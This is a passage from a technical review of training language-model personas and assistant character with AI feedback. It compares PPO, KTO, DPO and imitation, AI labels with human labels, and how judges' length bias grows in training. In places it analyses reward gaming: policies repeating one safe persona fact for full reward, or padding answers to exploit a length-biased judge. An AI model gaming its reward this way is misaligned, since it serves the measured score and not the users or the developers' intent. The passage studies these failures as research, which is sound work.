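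Researchers trained a separate model for each of three roles. One was a partner in open-ended conversation with a detailed life story. Another was a student with one of 27 learning styles, who should keep preferring that style whatever the teacher does. The third was a patient with a condition such as anxiety, depression or grief. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 39,000 lines of dialogue that three small models had generated.

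From there they continued in one of two ways. PPO had the model write new conversations and rewarded each consistent line. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) learned from the existing lines, each of which the judge's scores marked as desirable or undesirable. The table gives the share of lines that the judge considered consistent with the persona:

| Role | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO | PPO's relative gain over untrained |
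|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The percentages in the last column are relative changes. In absolute terms, the share of inconsistent lines fell from 38% to 2% for the conversation partner, from 18% to under 1% for the student, and from 34% to 10% for the patient.

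Some of the improvement came from SFT. SFT alone brought the conversation partner to 0.980, and PPO added 0.001. This is probably because the training dialogues also came from two other models, which were much more consistent in open conversation than the untrained Llama model, so Llama could improve by imitating them. For the student and the patient, SFT gave little or no benefit and PPO made a large difference.

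KTO left the student and the patient less consistent than before training, even though its labels came from the same judge as PPO's. Better labels therefore can't explain PPO's success. PPO may have worked better because the judge scored lines that the current policy had just written, so training could correct new mistakes as they appeared. Alternatively, KTO may have been poorly tuned.

PPO slowed the patient's drift out of character in longer conversations but did not stop it. The PPO model's score fell from 0.953 in ten-line conversations to 0.877 in 60-line ones, while the untrained model's fell from 0.738 to 0.571. Abdulhai and colleagues, however, describe consistency after PPO as stable or improving with length.

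When Abdulhai and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model play the depressed patient without training, it scored 0.639, no better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-32B scored 0.459. Yet training on the 70-billion-parameter model's judgments raised the smaller model's score to 0.904. Detecting a sudden change in the patient's mood is apparently much easier than playing the role consistently for 60 lines. A developer may therefore be able to use a judge to teach a persona that the judge can't maintain, which imitating the judge's own dialogue would not achieve.

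#### The reward is also the test

All the scores above come from the judge that supplied the reward, using the same question in training and testing. The test conversations were new, but they used existing personas, ten for each role. The results show that PPO raised the quantity it was maximising, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the patients became more realistic or how the model would play a persona it was not trained on.

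Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate 30 lines from the trained models, ten for each role. They say the ratings support the improvement, but in their main results they do not report how large it was by human ratings.

GPT-4o mini also rated ten conversations per role on broader qualities. The conversation partner scored 96% for coherence and 92% for persona quality. Despite scoring 0.904 for consistency, the patient scored only 50% for coherence, 65% for persona quality, 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for informativeness. Without the same ratings for the untrained patient, we can't tell whether PPO caused these weaknesses or failed to fix them.

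Training does not seem to have damaged the model's general abilities. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow ordinary instructions, one trained model won 22.5% of comparisons after adjusting for answer length, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

#### Consistent, but not necessarily realistic

The judge receives a persona and a single line without the earlier conversation, so it can't distinguish a patient whose mood improved because of what the therapist said from one who recovered for no reason.

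A sample conversation in the paper involves Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks discussing them is a waste of time. He begins by dismissing "therapy-nonsense". The therapist keeps gently asking what he is afraid of, and Henry eventually admits he fears being exposed as less capable than he appears. The judge marked this line as inconsistent because not expressing his emotions is part of Henry's persona.

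Many therapists would consider that admission the best moment of the session. Using the judge's verdict as a reward would teach the policy to keep Henry joking, however skilfully the therapist responded. A counsellor who practised on such a patient could learn that good questions make no difference. Abdulhai and colleagues propose letting characters develop in future versions.

A dull conversation can also earn a perfect score. In another sample, Anaís is a social work student who loves cooking, among many other things. She repeatedly tells a chef about her passion for bridging cultural gaps through food, and he tells her how inspiring this is. The judge rated all her lines consistent. A policy could earn the full reward by repeating one safe fact from the persona, since the reward doesn't measure whether a line responds to the other speaker or adds anything new.

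Abdulhai and colleagues left two possible changes untested. Showing the judge the whole conversation would let it take Henry's progress into account, but would make the prompts longer. Comparing two possible lines would help with Anaís, because a judge could prefer the less repetitive of two consistent answers.

### Claude ranking its own answers

Anthropic used pairwise AI feedback, or something very close to it, to train the character of an assistant with millions of users. Claude 3 was the first of its models trained this way. Claude ranked its own responses by how well they fitted a trait, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Feng and Jiang used a larger model as the judge, but Anthropic did not describe its ranking model as larger than the one being trained.

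The traits are first-person sentences. One begins "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives" and adds that Claude is not afraid to disagree with views it considers unethical, extreme or mistaken. Others describe what Claude is, for example that it has no body and can't remember past conversations. Anthropic mostly chose broad traits over particular opinions, partly so that Claude could respond to people with very different values.

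Claude had the traits in its prompt when it wrote the responses, so every candidate was an attempt to show them. The ranking then separated better attempts from worse ones. Training with the preference model was meant to build this distinction into the policy's weights, so that Claude would show the traits without having them in its prompt. Anthropic wanted only to "nudge" Claude's behaviour towards the traits and did not intend them as strict rules.

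When the same model writes and ranks the responses, a misunderstanding of a trait affects both steps. If Claude took open-mindedness to mean never reaching a conclusion, for example, it would write evasive responses and rank them highly, and the preference model would learn to reward evasion. Anthropic relied on its researchers' checks to catch such problems.

Anthropic's account of character training gives no measurements. Anthropic says many people found Claude 3 more engaging and interesting to talk to, and thinks character training may be part of the reason. It also says that engagement was not the main goal and that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait. Claude 3 differed from earlier models in many other ways, so estimating the effect of character training would require comparing the same model with and without it, using a judge other than Claude.

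The best-known use of the method is therefore among the weakest evidence of how well it works, though it does show that a leading developer considered the method practical enough for a released product.

### Personas trained with other rewards

Some or all of the improvement after RL might come from practice in answering thousands of prompts that contain personas, rather than from the judge's feedback. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because its reward ignores the persona.

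One experiment trained models on mathematics problems with an automatic checker that gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without personas in the prompts, this training made the model worse at staying in character. Its consistency score on PersonaGym, a role-playing test, fell from 3.19 to 3.06. With a randomly chosen persona added to each training prompt and the same reward, the score rose to 3.41.

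Their explanation uses the solution to the KL-penalised objective. Each way of answering has some chance μ of reaching the correct result. If the reward is 1 or 0, the best policy changes the share of each style as follows:

new share ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

Suppose the model answers a problem in a child's voice half the time and an expert's voice the other half, and is correct in 20% of the child-voice answers and 80% of the expert-voice answers. At β = 0.5, the factors in brackets are 2.28 and 6.11, so the child's voice falls from 50% to 27% of answers. As β approaches zero, its share falls to 20%. Childish language becomes rarer because it occurs more often in wrong answers, even though the checker never penalizes it directly.

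Training with mixed personas lets the model learn which approaches work while it is using a persona. Oh and colleagues argue that this prepares it better for personas it is given later. The training also reduced the harm from unsuitable personas. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, accuracy under the worst persona rose from 34.0% with ordinary training to 41.0%, while average accuracy barely changed.

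The gain on PersonaGym is modest, about 7% over the starting model, but it came without any feedback on persona fit. Neither Feng and Jiang nor Abdulhai and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same persona prompts with a reward that ignored the persona, which would show how much of their improvement depends on the judge's opinion of the persona. Training without persona feedback would probably not account for all of the improvement, since the patient's score rose much more, from 0.657 to 0.904, but the two tests use different scales and tasks.

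Human preferences can also teach a style. PERSA, which learned a professor's way of commenting on programming exercises, had a style score of 96.2% after training, against 34.8% for its base model. Ranjan and colleagues also report that correctness reached 100%. These high scores call for some caution. On one model, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the professor's wording, exceeded 98%, so the output must have been almost identical to the reference comments. The professor's feedback may have been highly formulaic, and copying a fixed formula is much easier than playing a patient whose therapist may say anything. The exercise set was also small, with only 200 examples, 20% of them for testing.

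A model can be trained to write the persona description. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents PLUS, a method in which a model learns to write a short summary of each user from past conversations. A reward model reads that summary and predicts which answers the user will prefer. The two models train together, so the first learns to write summaries that improve the reward model's predictions.

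SUMFORU has no such correction. If Qwen3-30B described a shopper wrongly, RL would reward summaries that fit the wrong description, and only evidence from the shopper could reveal the mistake. The suitability score is probably the closest thing SUMFORU has to such evidence, and RL made the least difference to it.

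## AI preferences compared with human labels and with imitation

Instead of training a persona on a larger model's preferences, a developer could have people label the pairs or train the policy to copy answers written by the larger model. AI labels compare well with human ones, at least on general quality. Imitation is a stronger alternative than human labeling because it draws on the same larger model and is simpler to run.

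### AI labels and human labels

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. Three human raters then ranked each set of answers from the two policies and the SFT model.

| Human raters preferred | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF to SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF to SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

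The small differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. In a third task, raters marked each reply as harmful or harmless. They found 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. RLAIF's lead in this task is statistically significant.

The AI labels did this well even though they produced less accurate reward models. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels matched held-out human preferences on 76.0% of pairs, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues point out that the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, which gives the model trained on human labels an advantage. It may have partly learned those raters' habits.

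The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age for someone who had not given one, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When annotators ranked 70 pairs of summaries without knowing which policy wrote them, the two policies' scores did not differ significantly.

These results don't establish that AI labels are as good for persona fit. Most readers value coherence, accuracy and coverage, so a judge can assess them well by knowing what people generally like. Suppose that general quality decides a shopper's preference in 80% of pairs and that her own priorities reverse it in the other 20%. A judge that ignores her persona and always picks the generally better response will agree with her 80% of the time, slightly more often than PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labels on summaries. But it will be wrong on every pair where her persona changes the preference.

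Hired raters may be no better than models at judging what a shopper would prefer. Lee and colleagues' raters gave their own opinions, but a stranger has to guess the shopper's opinions, and Dong and colleagues found that models guess about as well as strangers do. Lee and colleagues' result probably carries over best to an assistant's character, because the developer writes the standard and nobody has to guess a real person's tastes.

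### Gains without a larger judge

AI feedback can improve a policy even when the judge is no larger than the policy, which suggests that it does more than pass a larger model's abilities to a smaller one. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries, with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as both judge and policy. This judge agreed with people much less often than the large one, but raters still preferred the trained policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. The rate for the policy trained with the large judge was 71%, which is not significantly higher.

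The policy trained on direct scores from the same small model beat the SFT model 74% of the time and beat the policy trained on that model's pairwise labels 60% of the time.

The small judge was a general instruction-following model, while the policy had gone through extra training on Reddit summaries. On helpful dialogue, however, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and raters preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time. Copying the judge would have meant training the policy on its own answers, which on average gives it nothing new to learn. This is the clearest evidence that a model's judgements can improve a policy in a way that its answers can't, although longer answers account for part of these gains.

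A better judge still helps. Lee and colleagues' more detailed prompt raised the large judge's agreement with people only slightly, but raters preferred the resulting policy in 59% of comparisons. Labels can also improve without a larger judge. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes training a weak model on some labelled pairs, then using it to label many more. It argues that a far more capable model's feedback is not much better on some tasks.

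### Why judge answers instead of copying them?

Arguments for reinforcement learning over imitation usually start from the claim that judging is easier than writing. Liu and colleagues make that claim about people, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) extends it to trained models. In many tasks, the rule for identifying a good answer may be simpler than the procedure for producing one, and therefore learnable from fewer examples. For example, "put durability problems before price" is a short rule, but writing a good summary for every product takes much more skill.

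*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad. Judging can also take more compute than writing. To label a pair of lotion-review summaries in both orders, a model has to read the reviews twice, but it could write a summary after reading them once.

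Writing its own answer first may help a model judge other answers, which would suggest that judging is not always easier than writing. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 judge writes its own answer, uses it as a reference to criticise the candidates, and then chooses between them. Policies trained on the resulting labels did significantly better on benchmarks.

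Persona training gives mixed evidence on whether judging a persona is easier than playing it. The model Abdulhai and colleagues used as a judge played a depressed patient badly but could teach a smaller model to play one consistently. GPT-5.4, however, often failed to distinguish a reply that fitted a personality from near misses, even though models can write fluently in almost any style. Judging seems to be easier when the fault is obvious, like a sudden recovery, but may not be when the difference is subtle.

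#### What a comparison adds

Another argument is that comparisons, unlike examples, also identify answers to avoid. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, argues that imitation can teach a model anything a developer can demonstrate, but nothing that a developer can only judge. A model that imitates also becomes, at best, as good as its demonstrator.

An example, though, contains far more information than a label. A hard preference label holds at most one bit, while a 100-token summary holds 100 bits if the policy gives each token a probability of one half. Much of this information is incidental wording, but some of it may be what the policy is missing, such as a way of mentioning the leak that it would never have generated. Comparisons are a better use of the larger model when the policy already writes good answers some of the time and only needs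 to learn which ones they are.

#### Correcting the policy's own mistakes

Imitation also gives the policy no practice in handling its own errors. If every example transcript shows a patient who stays in character, the policy never learns what to do after it slips and says something cheerful. Reinforcement learning provides that practice because it scores the lines the policy writes after a slip.

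*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that training on a policy's new answers beats training on a fixed set of pairs, across different labellers and model sizes. This is hard to explain if a reward model trained on the old preferences scores the new answers, because the scores then add no information about what people want. The paper proposes that the benefit comes from the gap in difficulty between judging answers and writing them, so this argument partly depends on the first one.

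Sharma and colleagues found less sign that a model needs to learn from its own answers. They trained two models with DPO, once on pairs built with the model's own answers and once on pairs built with the other's. AlpacaEval gave these win rates:

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

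The choice of model mattered far more than the source of the answers. But both sets of pairs were fixed before training, so neither could correct mistakes that appeared during training. The experiment weakens the claim that a policy must learn from its own text, but it does not test whether a policy benefits from feedback as it changes.

### When imitating the judge works just as well

Sharma and colleagues mainly object to how researchers had measured RLAIF's gains. Many open models of the time learned first from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with answers from GPT-3.5, and then from the preferences of GPT-4, a much stronger model. The improvement in the second stage might only have made up for poor examples in the first.

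To test this, they held the prompts fixed and changed what the strong model supplied. In the RLAIF version, the model was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In the imitation version, GPT-4 wrote an answer to every prompt and the model was trained to imitate them. They repeated the comparison with several base models, and with Claude in place of GPT-4.

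Sharma and colleagues found that RLAIF beat imitation of GPT-3.5 by more than 10 percentage points in most cases. But imitating the strong model's answers did as well as RLAIF or better with every base model. When the strong model supplied both the first-stage examples and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing to imitation. They concluded that RLAIF clearly beats imitation only if the base model is strong enough and the judge is more capable than the model that wrote the examples.

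A policy trained to imitate GPT-4 did at least as well as the RLAIF policy, even though the test favored RLAIF in one respect. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for RLAIF training and also evaluated the results with the same prompt.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with an artificial problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitation moves the student to the teacher's level. Training on preferences between pairs of the student's own answers also improves it, but leaves it well short of the teacher because the pairs contain almost no excellent answers to reward. As with the simulated patient's rare flat reply, a weaker KL penalty could in theory help, but it would also let the student exploit errors in the reward.

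Unlike the artificial problem, the main experiment included one answer from the teacher in each training pair, so the policy saw text better than its own.

#### How far the objection reaches

The study's largest weakness is its evaluator. GPT-4 or Claude produced all the win rates, and a model trained to imitate GPT-4 will sound like GPT-4. If the evaluator favours text like its own, imitation gets an advantage unrelated to quality. Human ratings could have shown how large that advantage was.

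The study also used DPO on fixed pairs, while *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* found its gains when the policy kept writing new answers. Lee and colleagues' dialogue result is another counterexample, because a judge identical to the starting policy has no better answers to imitate. Sharma and colleagues themselves expect AI feedback to be promising when the labels are good and the pairs include enough strong answers. They do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, since people often prefer detailed answers that they would not bother to write.

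If the objection is right, reinforcement learning should have added little to SUMFORU, whose examples and rewards came from the same model. Its suitability scores barely improved, but the annotators still clearly preferred its summaries. None of Feng and Jiang's four versions received a further round of imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to credit the judge's preferences with the whole improvement.

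Imitation looks much less attractive for the simulated patient, because the larger model played that persona badly. A developer can easily check for this problem by asking the larger model to play the persona. If it does so well, the developer should try imitation first and add reinforcement learning only if the improvement justifies the extra effort.

Most projects need some imitation either way. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that needed SFT before its outputs were well-formed enough to grade.

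### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, describe a way to train an assistant's character on preference pairs without a judge. They began with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The student, a model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered the same prompts without the constitution.

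The method always labels the teacher's answer as preferred and trains the student with DPO. It also adds an ordinary imitation term with a weight of 0.1, so it falls between imitation and preference learning.

The fixed labels save much work and remove position bias, but they treat every difference between the two models as part of the persona. If GLM tends to give long answers or use a particular opening phrase, the student learns that too. If the teacher slips out of character on a prompt, its answer is still labeled better, even though a competent judge might have rejected it.

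In a second stage, the student generated 10,000 reflections on its character, including biographies and letters, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. It was then trained on this text with SFT to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas on each of three models. To test how deep the change went, they had the original model answer a question in its usual manner, then asked the trained one to "tell me more". A classifier had to recognise the persona from the second reply. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, rose as follows:

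| Student | After DPO | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

This test can't establish that a persona is well done, because a caricature is also easy to recognise. Maiya and colleagues had a judge compare the coherence of answers from trained models with answers from the same models prompted to adopt the persona. The judge preferred the trained models' answers 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, whose answers the trained models had learned to copy. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges.

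They report no notable loss of general ability except in a deliberately malicious persona. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with an ethical, candid persona and to 47.4% with a loving one. The drop may be peculiar to Qwen, since the other two models show none of that size for these personas, but it is relevant to developers training a candid assistant.

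Nobody has directly compared this recipe with reinforcement learning on the same personas. Maiya and colleagues, who have released their code and data, suggest replacing the DPO stage with reinforcement learning. That experiment would show whether a judge's choices between the student's own answers add anything to the teacher's examples.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few trusted ones

Developers can use human and AI labels together, but simply pooling them achieves little. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds, and the resulting policy beat the SFT model 71% of the time. A policy trained with human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

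Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the judge's error and then subtract it. Suppose a judge prefers the longer summary in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 similar pairs that people have also labelled, the judge prefers the longer one 78% of the time and people do so 60% of the time. The judge's excess is 18 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 62%. Their method applies the same subtraction to the DPO loss:

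corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss − human loss on the small set)

If the answers in the small set came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the policy's.

Xia and colleagues tested the correction on summaries, using a small judge that they had deliberately biased towards longer ones. With trusted labels for 20% of the data, simply mixing them with the judge's labels gave a win rate of 71.8% against reference summaries, and the correction raised it to 74.6%. Using trusted labels throughout gave 81.6%, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. With only 5% trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate by 2.4 points according to the main evaluator, but by only 0.4 according to a second one, which is within the margin of error.

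Subtracting the error has a price when human labels are few, because a small sample gives a noisy estimate of the judge's bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of the correction. With plenty of AI labels, the best fraction is:

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the bias that the AI labels introduce into each training update, n is the number of human labels, and S measures the variation in human labels that the AI labels can't predict. If B² is 1 and S is 100, a third of the correction is justified with 50 human labels and 90% of it with 900. If the AI labels introduce almost no bias, almost none of the correction is justified.

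In the DPO experiment, this method predicted held-out preferences correctly 72% of the time with 5% trusted labels. Training on trusted labels alone reached 64% with the same 5%, and 68% with 30%. However, the "AI" labels were true labels with 10% flipped at random, and random errors are much easier to correct than a consistent bias.

The reward-model experiments used labellers that were actually biased, and simply mixing their labels with trusted ones could reduce accuracy. When the labeller agreed with people on 66% of pairs, mixing gave 64% accuracy, compared with 66% from trusted labels alone and 73% from *ABC-Align*. But *ABC-Align* also raised accuracy from 66% to 71% with a labeller that agreed with people exactly half the time. Such labels contain almost no information about preferences, so some of the method's advantage must come from another source, perhaps steadier training.

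Models often supplied the "human" labels in these experiments. Claude Haiku 5.5 provided Xia and colleagues' trusted labels for summaries and dialogue, and GPT-4 provided the preferences in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in Frankel and colleagues' DPO experiment. The results show that a little trusted data can correct a less trusted judge, whoever supplies that data. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this with actual human labels. It applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results competitive with fully human-labelled training, using far fewer human labels.

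Hired raters can detect an AI judge's preference for long summaries, but finding out whether it misunderstands what shoppers want requires labels from the shoppers themselves. Correcting the judge with human labels also assumes that the labelled prompts resemble the rest. In persona training, the shopper is part of the prompt, so the shoppers who provide labels must resemble the others. If the few hundred who volunteer are unusually patient or fond of reviews, the method will correct the judge towards their tastes and apply the result to everyone else.

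## The bias toward longer answers

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two equally good answers. A judge that often chooses longer answers doesn't necessarily have this bias, because longer answers are often more complete. Suppose one summary of a set of lotion reviews says that the bottle leaks, and a longer one adds that the replacement leaked too. A good judge should choose the longer one. If the extra sentence instead says only that leaks can be a concern for many buyers, the two summaries are equally good, and a judge that keeps choosing the longer one is biased.

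### Measuring the bias

To separate bias from a fair preference, researchers need either an outside standard of quality or pairs they have built to be equally good. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used human labels as the standard. They had already seen GPT-4 choose the longer of two answers almost every time the difference in length was large, but those longer answers might really have been better. Their measure compares two rates of disagreement:

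verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees, when people preferred the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees, when people preferred the longer answer)

A judge that disagrees with people on 45% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer, and on 12% of the other pairs, scores 0.33. On a set of conversations with an assistant, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Both models are long out of date, but *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, still uses essentially the same measure.

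The measure accounts for people's own preference for longer answers, but it can count random errors as a bias toward length. Suppose people and a judge both choose the longer answer 60% of the time, but the judge does so at random. The judge will disagree with people on 60% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer and on 40% of the others, for a score of 0.20, even though it favors longer answers no more than they do. Saito and colleagues point out that the measure also treats an answer that is one word longer the same as one that is three times as long.

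Soumik built pairs with a known correct verdict. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded rewrite of the other, meant to add no new facts, so the judge should have called a tie. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter. Another 25 pairs matched a thorough answer of about 485 words with the same answer cut to roughly 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete.

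| Judge | Padding, minimal prompt | Padding, rubric and reasoning, both orders | Chose the complete answer, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With a minimal prompt, three of the five judges favoured padding. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concision by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. All five recognised the fuller answer when there was one, so the judges that favoured padding could still detect differences in content.

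The prompt in the middle column gave the best agreement with people for several of these judges, but it also strengthened the preference for longer answers in four of the five, including the two that had shown no such preference. This is a concern for anyone choosing a judge prompt. A judge asked to assess completeness and depth may rate longer answers higher because they contain more material.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, so in those 16 the original counted as the longer answer.

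#### Newer judges

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and results for later models conflict. *Reliability without Validity* reports a correlation below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict for all 21 of its judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Values this close to zero for every judge suggest an insensitive measure rather than a near absence of bias, because even a fair judge should show some correlation if longer answers tend to be more complete. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two judges that most favored padded answers in Soumik's test, score only 0.0011 and 0.0025. The paper also limits the finding to one prompt, with the judges' built-in reasoning switched off.

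Other recent work still finds a link between length and preference. Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a set length, but the first drafts often missed it. When four judges compared those drafts, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons. Some of those wins were probably deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, finds a weaker link in two newer judges, with correlations of 0.13 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.14 for Qwen3.8-27B. Even a weak link can matter when two models are close. Under the Qwen judge, one model beat its rival in 52.8% of comparisons overall, but in only 48.1% of those where the two answers were within 20% of each other in length.

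A developer can't assume from this that a particular judge is free of the bias, but could test it with little effort on fifty padded pairs in the style of the actual task.

### What the bias does in training

A length bias that would only distort the scores in an evaluation changes the model itself when it is part of the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, notes that the policy directly controls the length of its answers. In its experiments, the policy exploited any remaining dependence of the reward on length, and answers grew or shrank depending on how strongly the reward had been corrected for length.

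Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF and RLHF both made summaries about a quarter longer. The average length was 132 characters for the SFT model, 164 after RLAIF and 161 after RLHF. Because raters may prefer longer summaries for their length alone, the researchers estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for a ratio of 1.

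| Comparison with the SFT model | Uncorrected | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF, summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF with a small judge, summaries | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring with a small judge, summaries | 74% | 65% |
| RLAIF, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |

On summaries, correcting for length shrinks RLAIF's lead over an even split from 21 points to 9, so length accounts for more than half of it. The large judge's small advantage over the small one disappears. On dialogue, length explains very little. The policy trained on human labels came to write outputs almost as long as those of the policy trained on AI labels, so AI judges are not the only source of the problem. Lee and colleagues also tried a third set of human preferences, from Stanford, and found that neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful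 improvement after the correction.

These corrected figures could be too low. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the regression also removes the part of the summaries' advantage that came from being more informative. Lee and colleagues add that their method works only if the regression captures the true relationship between length and preference.

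#### How a small bias grows

Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that reproduces this preference gives the longer answer an extra reward of:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

At the best policy for the KL-penalised reward, with Lee and colleagues' β of 0.05, this gap multiplies the odds of the longer answer by:

e^(0.20 / 0.05) = e⁴ ≈ 55

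If the SFT model wrote the longer version 10% of the time, a bias barely visible in the labels would make the best policy write it 86% of the time. The effect also compounds, so if a second padded sentence earned another 0.20 in reward, the odds of the doubly padded answer would rise by a factor of about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the reward model copies the judge exactly and that the developer does not rescale its scores. Lee and colleagues did rescale them, multiplying the reward by 1 − β, or 0.95, which lowers the factor from 55 to about 45. If the two answers were instead compared directly and rewarded with their win probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, their rewards would differ by only 0.10 and the factor would be about 7.

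Reward models can also add their own length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a standard Bradley–Terry model, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length.

Above all, the formula describes the end point of training, which real runs seldom approach. For Llama 3.3 in Soumik's test, a score of 0.44 without any ties would mean choosing the longer answer 72% of the time, and the factor at β = 0.05 would be about 160 million. No ordinary training run changes a policy that much. Larger differences in quality between the answers the policy samples can also easily obscure a reward gap of 0.20. Lee and colleagues also chose their final policy from four candidates, partly by reading a dozen examples, which gave them a chance to reject one that produced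 rambling summaries. Their summaries grew by only a quarter. The formula is most useful as a warning that training favors longer answers, and that further training or a smaller β would increase this pressure.

### Terse and talkative personas

For general quality, a developer might reasonably decide that answers should be no longer than necessary. For a persona, the judge may need to assess whether an answer's length suits the character. A depressed patient who answers "Fine, I suppose" is in character, and a lonely one who tells the therapist about the neighbour's dog may be too.

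Most people tend to prefer longer answers. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each additional 100 characters in a model's opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people ask for and what they reward, finds that 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings of other conversations. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds that preferences for length vary less, relative to the average, than preferences for features such as emoji and tables.

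A judge that favours length may therefore agree with people quite well on average while failing the minority who want short answers. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant from a profile, its preference for length was about as strong as that of the participants as a group. But even when given a participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite of four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

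Subtracting a fixed amount for length doesn't solve this. Suppose a longer reply should win 40% of the time for a terse patient and 60% for a talkative one. The judge notices only half of this difference between them and adds a bias of 0.2 to the log-odds of every longer reply:

| | Terse patient | Talkative patient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct preference for the longer reply | 40% | 60% |
| Judge's preference | 50% | 60% |
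| After a penalty of 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| After a penalty of 0.4 | 40% | 50% |

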